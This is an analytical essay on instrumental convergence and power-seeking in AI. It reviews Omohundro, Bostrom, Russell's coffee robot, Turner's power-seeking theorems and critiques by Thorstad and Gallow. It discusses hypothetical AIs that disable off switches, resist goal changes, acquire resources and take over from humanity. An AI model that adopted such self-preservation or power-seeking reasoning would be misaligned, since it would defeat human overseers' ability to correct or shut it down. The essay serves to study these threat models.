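# Instrumental convergence and power-seeking in human-speed and accelerated human-like agents

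## What the thesis claims

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take control from humanity rely heavily on this thesis. But the thesis covers anything that chooses means to reach ends, so if it holds, it should hold for a person, and for a mind that thinks like a person but runs thousands or millions of times faster.

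In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, health, knowledge, allies and high office all give an agent power in this sense. Researchers who prove theorems about power use more exact definitions, which differ from one another. People worry most about takeover, in which an agent or group of agents gains lasting control over humanity without its consent.

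*Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on GreaterWrong by members of the online forum LessWrong, uses the example of plane tickets. Almost everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket, but hardly anyone wants a ticket for its own sake. One passenger may be flying to a funeral and another to a trade fair. Both bought a ticket because they needed one to get there, without any separate urge to buy tickets.

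Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the same reasoning to survival in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In a later exchange with other AI researchers, quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell reduced the case to a toy decision problem. The robot gets reward only for delivering coffee, a human has some probability *p* of switching it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. Pressing the button raises the robot's probability of success from 1 − *p* to 1, so the best plan includes pressing it however small *p* is, even if the robot has no survival instinct or desire for power.

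The toy problem is sound, but it depends on three conditions. The first is that pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If it had a downside of size *c*, on a scale where the coffee is worth 1, the robot would press only when *p* was larger than *c*. The second is that the robot understands its situation. As the Alignment Forum entry on the example notes, an agent that doesn't understand that being off would stop the coffee from arriving has no such reason to press the button. The third is that the robot cares only about coffee. Russell's remedy changes this last condition. He would build a machine whose purpose is to realise human values and leave it uncertain what those values are. A human reaching for the switch then gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something wrong, so it gains by leaving the switch alone.

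### The drives of a chess robot

The general argument predates the coffee robot example. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) listed several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have and "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), goes through the argument step by step, using a chess-playing robot as the example. The robot is an optimiser, meaning that it chooses the actions it expects to score highest by its own goals. The argument applies whether the robot runs on neural networks or a theorem prover.

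Self-improvement comes first. A robot that makes its chess algorithm more efficient does the work once and plays better chess from then on, so few actions are more useful to it. Self-improvement is also among the riskiest actions, because an edit that subtly altered the robot's goals would last too. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings and write its goals down clearly before it changes anything. Omohundro also expected it to become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles indefinitely, burning fuel and ending up no better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids every such loop only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is a consistent scoring of outcomes. A system able to edit itself has a reason to remove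 these weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

Goal preservation follows from the same reasoning. If someone rewrote a book-loving agent so that it loved burning books, its future actions would work against what it values now, so it resists the change. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might change its utility function if the function refers to itself in some peculiar way, or takes up so much memory that deleting an unused part saves resources. The third exception, which he found most interesting and credited to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict might deliberately acquire a taste for costly revenge and show it to its rivals to deter them.

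The coffee argument also applies to self-protection, since a robot can't play chess if it is unplugged. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the argument to hardening the robot's hardware, checking its data for errors and keeping copies of it in distant places. The argument for acquiring resources rests on physics, because every computation and action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Having more of these allows a better result for almost any goal. The chess robot could use more processors, and money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

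Wanting processors does not by itself lead to robbing banks. That step needs an extra assumption, which Omohundro stated openly, that nothing in the robot's utility function counts against murder. He compared the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". The robot wants resources because they are useful, but it is willing to kill for them because it has no other goals that weigh against killing.

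### Five convergent values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave its most influential definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these values. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, which nobody feels towards filing a tax return, even though filing one is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies.

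Bostrom named five such values. Self-preservation helps with any goal that extends into the future, because the agent will still be there to work on it. Goal-content integrity, his term for keeping one's final goals unchanged, helps because an agent that keeps its goals will go on promoting them. He thought this more fundamental than self-preservation, because software can copy itself and need not care about losing one copy as long as something with the same goals carries on.

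Bostrom's exceptions to goal-content integrity go further than Omohundro's, and several are familiar from everyday life. An agent may adopt the final goal of keeping its word so that others will trade with it. It may change its final goals because other people have preferences about what it values, or because it has always wanted to become more compassionate. A person deciding to have a child may not care much for children but may correctly predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake.

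Cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and more knowledge, improves decisions on any subject. Bostrom expected less pressure towards perfect rationality than Omohundro did. An agent with slightly incoherent beliefs loses little if nobody offers it bets that exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them. An agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. An agent may also stop needing some of its intelligence, as a sea squirt larva does when it attaches itself to a rock for life and then digests part of its brain.

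Technological perfection means finding ways to get more of what the agent values out of the same inputs, so what counts as an improvement depends on the agent. Handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, since the machines made cloth cheaper and the weavers' skills worthless.

Bostrom gives resource acquisition the longest treatment. People gather far more than they need to live on, and he attributed much of this to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence. He thought a machine without a social life might still seek more than a modest amount, because advanced enough technology could turn matter and energy into computers, backups or defences, which serve nearly any goal. Self-copying space probes would also make distant resources very easy to acquire. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep recounting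 the paperclips, because each check would make success a little more certain.

That last case works only if the agent can gain extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Bostrom acknowledged this and added that accumulating resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to expand or that face rivals of similar strength. His most dramatic conclusions concern a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) that has no serious opposition. A person, even a very fast-thinking one, would start out among billions of other people who already own things.

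### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The argument that instrumental convergence is dangerous depends on this premise. If every sufficiently intelligent agent came to care about human welfare, such agents would still gather resources, but they would use them to help people, and convergence would be little cause for alarm. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A planner of any ability could use that skill to calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed small exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent.

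In a survey of the field in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe an objection from Müller and Cannon, who accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense but deny that narrow intelligence would be enough to threaten humanity. Müller and Cannon argue that a system that dangerous would also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, and that it would drop arbitrary goals as it sought ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. This is a strong reply to the claim that general intelligence guarantees decency, but it leaves open how often the two occur together.

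A related worry comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the framework, alongside the messiness of human motivation. If anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would be moved by them, a highly intelligent agent might seem bound to become good. Bostrom had anticipated this worry, arguing that an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

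Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Bales and colleagues report Ben Goertzel's point that designers' intentions, training material and technical limits will all constrain the goals of real systems. The relevant question is then whether power serves the goals those systems actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. GreaterWrong defends the thesis but concedes something similar. A person who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, even if most of the other preferences they might have had would favour doing so.

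### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent would do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates these into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help achieve most final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would in fact pursue those means. He adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is the claim that agents would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Fear of takeover depends on this third claim, but Thorstad objects that its defenders have mostly argued for the weaker two.

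More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds for money. He still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in moderation, and hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people will seek great wealth if it seriously harms others, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity. So we can't infer from a thing's usefulness alone that an agent will pursue it, or from moderate pursuit that the agent will pursue it to a catastrophic degree.

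Even an agent with a single goal may also not pursue every means that is useful to it. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, which is better than staying at home, but so will a $400 ticket. GreaterWrong uses this example to argue that a means must be better than the alternatives before we should expect an agent to choose it, but doubts that something as broad as "acquire resources" often has a better alternative. It applies the same test to respect for property. An agent that cares only about making paperclips will trade with people only as long as trading yields more paperclips than taking what they have.

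Defenders of the thesis can accept everything Thorstad says about banks. His restraint comes from his other final goals, which the agents they fear do not have. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for years, then destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits that way. Thorstad answers that someone has to show that real artificial agents would be so indifferent to everything else, and that pointing to the usefulness of power does not show it. He is right that this has to be shown. But Bostrom's machine remains possible, and a long record of good behaviour would not rule it out, since the machine would behave well for as long as it expected more digits from cooperating.

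### Human-like minds as a test

Much therefore depends on the agent's final goals, which are unknown for an arbitrary agent. They are partly known for a human-like agent, one whose motives and reasoning resemble a person's. The clearest example is an emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as the brain's owner did. An AI model trained on human text is only partly human-like. An accelerated agent is a human-like agent that thinks faster than a biological human but otherwise in the same way. Its speed-up factor is the number of years of thinking it does per calendar year. At a factor of a thousand, it does nearly three years of thinking in a calendar day, and at a factor of a million, it does a year of thinking in about half a minute.

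Bostrom treated human-like minds as a special case. He wrote that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do: trust that its designers gave it the goal they intended, reason from convergent instrumental values, or, if it began as a copy of a person, expect it to inherit that person's motives. He advised caution about inheritance, because copying or later enhancement could corrupt the motives. Still, when inheritance applies, an observer can start from that person's motives instead of an arbitrary goal.

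Instrumental convergence should apply to human-like agents too. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) extended his drives to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including biological minds, companies and bacteria. But knowing that an agent has human motives does not settle whether it will seek power. People care about one another and about fairness, which restrains them, but they also value several of the convergent means for their own sake. Most want to live even if it serves no further purpose, and many enjoy status. A person may therefore seek power for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence, so examples of ambitious people are weaker evidence for the thesis than they seem.

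Thorstad gives two reasons why hardly anyone tries to rule the world. People expect to fail, and most of them find the prospect unappealing. The two reasons nearly always occur together in ordinary people, so it is hard to tell how much each one restrains them. Accelerating a person could help separate the reasons, because a large enough speed-up might remove the expectation of failure while leaving the person's motives at least initially unchanged. If distaste is what restrains people, the accelerated person should stay restrained, but if it is mostly the poor odds, restraint should weaken as the speed-up factor rises.

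## Theorems about reward-maximising agents

Omohundro's chess robot robs banks only because of an extra assumption about what it values, and such assumptions are easy to miss in a verbal argument. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, which requires them to state their assumptions. However, their theorems concern simplified agents in simplified worlds.

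Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. It resembles a one-player board game. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number as its reward whenever it visits the state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward on average.

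The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. Despite the name, a higher rate means a more patient agent. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0.99, about 90% as much. When γ reaches 1, the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so what it earns or loses before reaching its final situation makes no difference.

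### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), one of the earliest attempts, used a different model, in which the universe is made up of separate regions. At each step the agent divides a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology, among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the strategy that leads to the highest total score.

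The theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it borrows from the pool and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that every state of that region gets the same score. If a cheap lunch exists there, and it needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This result is weak because it shows only that taking the resources does not lower the agent's score. A second, stronger theorem shows that if the extra resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

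A third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, up to a limit. If the region's best and worst states differ by 5 points of reward, and the region's resources would bring in 8 points elsewhere, every optimal strategy still extracts them. The theorem guarantees nothing if they would bring in only 3.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits showing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others. If a region has no weight, the agent burns every bit there, or all but one, provided the other regions start with enough 0s to use the energy on. If a region has some weight, the agent flips or burns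 the 0s there until at most one is left. In both cases, people who lived in the region and liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The theorems are useful because they show what a reassuring argument would have to establish. For example, the physicist Frank Tipler had argued that space holds so many resources that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In the model, resources elsewhere don't protect Earth, however rich they are, because the agent can take both. It spares Earth only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought this unlikely, because each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

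Thorstad (2024) replied in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the first two theorems add little to what we already knew. An agent that cares nothing for humanity will treat it badly, just as Thorstad, who cares little for coffee beans, grinds some every morning. He objected to the third theorem that the weight on the human region is set outside the model, presumably by the designers, who could make it large. The agent would then move resources into the human region instead of out of it.

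He is right that nothing in the model implies a small weight. But a large weight is not enough to protect the people in the Bit Universe, because an agent that gives their region a large weight fills it with 1s, whatever pattern they wanted. The designers would need to get both the region's weight and its scoring right. How close they would come depends on how the agent acquires its goals, which the model leaves out. The model also puts no limit on the agent's ability to find the best strategy, and it places the agent outside its universe, which makes even the agent's destruction awkward to represent.

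### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, returned to Markov decision processes and asked what optimal policies usually look like. They measured power by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

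Here *V*(*s*) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in *s* and acts optimally for *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step. Without it, the total would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it collects the same reward forever. That reward averages ½, so the power of the shutdown state is ½. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages ⅔. With nine states to choose from, the power is 9/10. Each additional option increases power, but by less than the one before.

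These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function in the average rewards the agent for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state "usually" has more power than another without first deciding which goals are likely.

### Counting relabellings

They solved this by counting the ways of relabelling the states. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can end up in any of ten states and stay there. One is shutdown and the other nine are different ways of carrying on. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to the ten states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them. So shutdown is best for 10% of these reward functions, and some form of carrying on is best for the other 90%. The percentages are the same whichever ten rewards we choose.

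Turner and colleagues defined "most reward functions" by considering every version of a reward function that can be made by swapping its rewards among the states. One option is favoured over another by most reward functions if, whatever function we start from, it is better under at least as many versions as it is worse. Turner and colleagues applied the same test to probability distributions over reward functions, to cover cases where an observer is unsure what the agent's rewards are.

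"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, once we swap the names of some pairs of states. The paper also proves a result about actions. Suppose one action leads to a region containing a copy of the region that another action leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many relabellings of the reward function as the second. Both results hold at every discount rate, but few realistic environments have the symmetry they require.

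The paper's main theorem requires less symmetry but assumes the agent is perfectly patient. The theorem covers only the patterns of behaviour that the agent can settle into in the long run. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another set, and neither shares any states with the remaining patterns, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Such an agent therefore tends not to end up in any given state that leads only back to itself, as shutdown usually does. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour escaping a nearby ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

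The theorem is about where the agent ends up, so a robot might still pause in the middle of a room, but it would tend not to stay there forever. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave it. Gaining power is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔. With random rewards, the move to the less powerful state is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

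Perfect patience is also a demanding assumption. An agent with γ = 1 would accept a one-off loss of any size for a slightly better permanent situation. Hardly any human thinks this way, so the main theorem does not carry over directly to human-like agents. Turner and colleagues showed that an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left to future work how far results about which action is optimal also carry over to γ near 1.

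### Dreamland

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad tested the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and all it does there is something like counting sheep. Thorstad required only that Dreamland be large enough. If it has 90 states in which the agent can stay, and the nine ways of carrying on remain, there are 99 possible end states, and about 91% of reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

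Thorstad argued that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then the danger could easily be remedied by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 90 states are equivalent. He has some sympathy with this second reply, but accepting it means giving up on counting states. If 90 harmless states are no more attractive than one, we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

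The second reply is surely right about real agents. A machine that wants paperclips gets none in any of the 90 states. The 10% and the 91% both depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and an agent's behaviour shouldn't depend on that. A defender of the theorem could count the features an agent cares about instead of states, but would then have to say what real agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

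Dreamland does not undermine the informal argument for avoiding shutdown, which starts from a particular goal and works out what helps achieve it. Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay on, however many ways of being off there are. The theorem was meant to remove the need for a particular goal, and Dreamland casts doubt on that step.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Even if we set Dreamland aside and accept that 90% of reward functions favour carrying on, this falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires agents to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

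Thorstad pointed out that power in their sense is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. An agent could want it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also doubted that an agent has to disempower people to keep its options open, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people leaves fewer agents to interact with.

In the example with ten end states, none of the nine ways of carrying on need involve taking over. If exactly one of them is a world under the agent's permanent control, that state is best for 10% of reward functions, the same share as shutdown. The theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding any single end state, including that one.

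The counting would favour takeover only if taking control let an agent reach states it could not reach otherwise. If six of the nine states are open only to an agent that has first taken control, then taking control is part of the best plan for 60% of reward functions. People who worry about takeover believe that the real world is like this, since an agent in control of the world could do far more with it than one that has to bargain with everyone else. That may be true, but it is an assumption that the theorem does not prove. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

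The count also does not measure how strongly a reward function favours an option. A reward function that rates carrying on at 0.81 and shutdown at 0.80 counts the same as one that rates them at 1 and 0. An optimal agent would avoid shutdown in both cases, but in the first, a small lasting penalty for resisting would be enough to make it accept shutdown. So even if a large majority of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, the incentive to avoid it may be weak.

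### What the count predicts

Thorstad also objects that the vote count is informative about an actual agent only if that agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions of its values. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would have done with shuffled values does not affect its behaviour.

He gave the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and a crime is the best option in 18 of them. But listing more crimes does not make him more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing and his understanding of other people, which did not make all 24 assignments equally likely.

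Likewise, if an artificial agent's designers make shutdown the top-rated state 19 times out of 20, 95% of their agents will accept being shut down, even though 90% of the relabellings still favour carrying on. Turner and colleagues already noted that some relabellings may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

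The count is therefore most useful when we know nothing about an agent's goals, and any evidence about those goals, such as evidence of human-like motives, should override it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used a more abstract framework and likewise found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought the claim might have limited value for prediction.

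However, Thorstad's own conclusion also needs evidence. He thinks that a superintelligent agent whose training was far from perfect would still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. His objection to the counting argument does not establish this prediction about how training works.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems are rarely optimal, so theorems that assume optimality may not apply to them. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the power-seeking result to policies that are close to optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality requirement altogether.

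They replaced it with a property called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it picks an outcome from the first set, shuffling its goals can make it pick one from the second. Suppose there are always *n* different shuffles that work, and that they never turn two different versions of the goals into the same one. Then for every version of the goals that leads to the first set, at least *n* lead to the second. In the example with ten end states, *n* is 9, because we can swap shutdown's reward with that of any of the other nine.

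A Pac-Man example shows how little this requires of the agent. Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible arrangements. The table shows how many of the six make survival more likely than death, and how many make death more likely, under different decision rules.

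| How the agent chooses | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Usually picks higher utility, with some randomness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks at random and ignores utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

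Only the last agent tends to choose death, because changing its goals never changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the tendency to favour the larger set holds for a wide range of decision rules, including all those that depend only on the expected utility of the options. They also showed that this tendency grows in proportion to the number of options. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

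This answers the objection that the original theorems cover only perfect optimisers, but it does not answer Thorstad's objections. If anything, the table strengthens them. An agent that picks at random survives more often than not, and so does an agent that tries to do as badly as possible. Neither has any interest in power. They survive because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Since the tendency is proportional to the number of options, the 90 states of Dreamland would be favoured over the nine ways of carrying on by ten to one.

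Retargetability still helps to show what would make an agent safe. If designers could train an agent to accept shutdown whatever other goals they gave it, that agent would resemble the one in the last row, and the theorem would not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli suspected, however, that progress in AI makes algorithms easier to redirect by changing their rewards. Their example was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored too poorly to get out of the first room, whatever the rewards were. An algorithm that can explore further will stay in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, because it can find a key there. If swords are worth more, it will leave to look for one. They argued that being easier to redirect is much of what makes a better algorithm useful. From there they speculated that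 advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world. Thorstad replied that this claim goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

### Goals that agents learn in training

Turner had also come to doubt an assumption behind this speculation, that a trained agent's goals look like the reward function its designers used. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli admitted that they were using "reward function" loosely. Reward changes a neural network during training, but the trained network need not be trying to get reward. They cited Turner's essay from that year, *Reward is not the optimization target*. If Turner is right, we can't apply a theorem about most reward functions directly to most trained agents without first knowing what training does to an agent's goals.

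Turner and Tadepalli also listed cases in which their theorems would give no cause for concern. An agent whose goals match human interests might avoid shutdown for good reasons. An agent's decisions might not be retargetable, or might be retargetable only between immediate actions, such as jumping or climbing, and not between final outcomes. They also wrote that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

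Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theory. They assumed that an agent learns some goal in training, and they modelled this goal as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. They then considered every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved identically to one that wanted to reach the end.

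Suppose the agent is in an entirely new situation, from which it can never return to any state it saw in training, and it can choose to shut down. Its training doesn't determine how it values the states ahead, so we can shuffle their rewards and the goal will still fit the training. In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can return to *n* other states again and again. If it is patient enough, it will choose shutdown only when shutdown has a higher reward than each of those states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of them then makes shutdown the worse choice. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is again 90% when there are nine such states.

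This partly answers Thorstad's objection that the original model left out learning, because Krakovna and Kramar showed that fitting the training data does not by itself rule out avoiding shutdown. But to get from 90% of goals to a 90% chance, they had to assume that training picks at random from all the goals that fit the data. They listed this among the assumptions they hoped later work would relax. It amounts to assuming that nothing the agent learned in training carries over to new situations, which Thorstad disputes.

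The paper's own CoinRun example counts against assuming that an agent's values in new situations are random. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere in the level, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but a simple one that carried over from training. An agent with random values for everything it had not yet seen would have had no reason to favour the end. An agent trained to defer to people might likewise keep deferring in new situations, or it might carry over something that only looked like deference in training. The theorem treats both kinds of agent as if training had taught them nothing about shutdown.

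## Results that assume little about goals or surroundings

The theorems about reward-maximising agents assume that an agent adds up rewards step by step, or that its resources grow by particular rules. Few people judge their lives by a running total of rewards, so those results apply only loosely to human-like agents. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Tarsney tried to avoid these assumptions. Both used decision theory, the study of rational choice, and assumed that an agent maximises expected utility but left open what it values.

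Tarsney describes the agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. Suppose a woman can take a job that guarantees her a modest income, or start a firm. The firm has a 50% chance of failing and leaving her broke. If it survives, she can sell it and live in comfort, or expand it, with even odds of becoming rich or going broke.

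A strategy specifies what she will do at every choice she might reach. Starting the firm and then selling it gives her a 50% chance of comfort and a 50% chance of being broke. Starting it and then expanding gives her a 25% chance of riches and a 75% chance of being broke. Decision theorists call each of these sets of probabilities a lottery. The lotteries open to her describe everything she can bring about.

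The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. An observer who doesn't know her goals can treat the utility of each outcome as a random number and ask which choice she is more likely to make. Gallow and Tarsney both do this, but with different assumptions about how the numbers arise.

### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes the claim that power is useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and he sets out to test the second claim.

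In his model, Sia's desires are about whole possible worlds, and each world includes the choice that led to it, so Sia can care about how things came about as well as how they turned out. Each world gets a random score for how strongly Sia desires it. Every world has the same expected score, and scores above that average are as likely as scores equally far below it. Each world's score is independent of the others.

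If Sia has a single decision to make between two acts, these assumptions make each act equally likely to be the better one, even if the acts are robbing a bank and dancing the Macarena.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, assuming also that the scores of all worlds follow the same bell curve. Suppose one act leads to a known world, and two others each amount to a coin flip between two worlds. A coin flip's expected utility is the average of two random scores, so it is less likely to be extreme. The known world is therefore more likely than either coin flip to be the best option, as well as the worst, and Sia chooses it about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%. Gallow doubts that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. For example, Sia may leave more to chance by improving its own mind, since it can't tell in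 advance what a cleverer Sia would choose.

Two more biases appear when Sia makes a series of decisions. One favours choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for five days, can take only one, and must take the fifth if it has passed up the others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that stick to a plan made at the start and in agents that reconsider at every step, though its size may differ between the two.

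The other bias favours keeping one's current desires, which supports Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires to guarantee that it chooses *a*. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets Sia pick the better of two. If all three worlds' scores follow the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time. Gallow considers goal-content integrity the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he expects exceptions in other decisions.

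### More choices without more power

Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. It faces the same choice again after each round it survives. Other things being equal, a Sia that settles on a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most plans begin with a round of roulette.

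The example works because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. Outside the game, surviving usually leaves an agent with far more decisions to make than dying does, so the same bias would favour survival. Still, Gallow is right that the answer depends on the details of the decision.

The details also affect whether Sia would favor human extinction. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but they also force decisions on it, so a world without people might leave it fewer choices to make. A plan to wipe out humanity would also leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. In a discussion on GreaterWrong, Gallow wrote that more plans involve seeking power but that those plans are less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

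Even a clear bias toward an act may not make it likely. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

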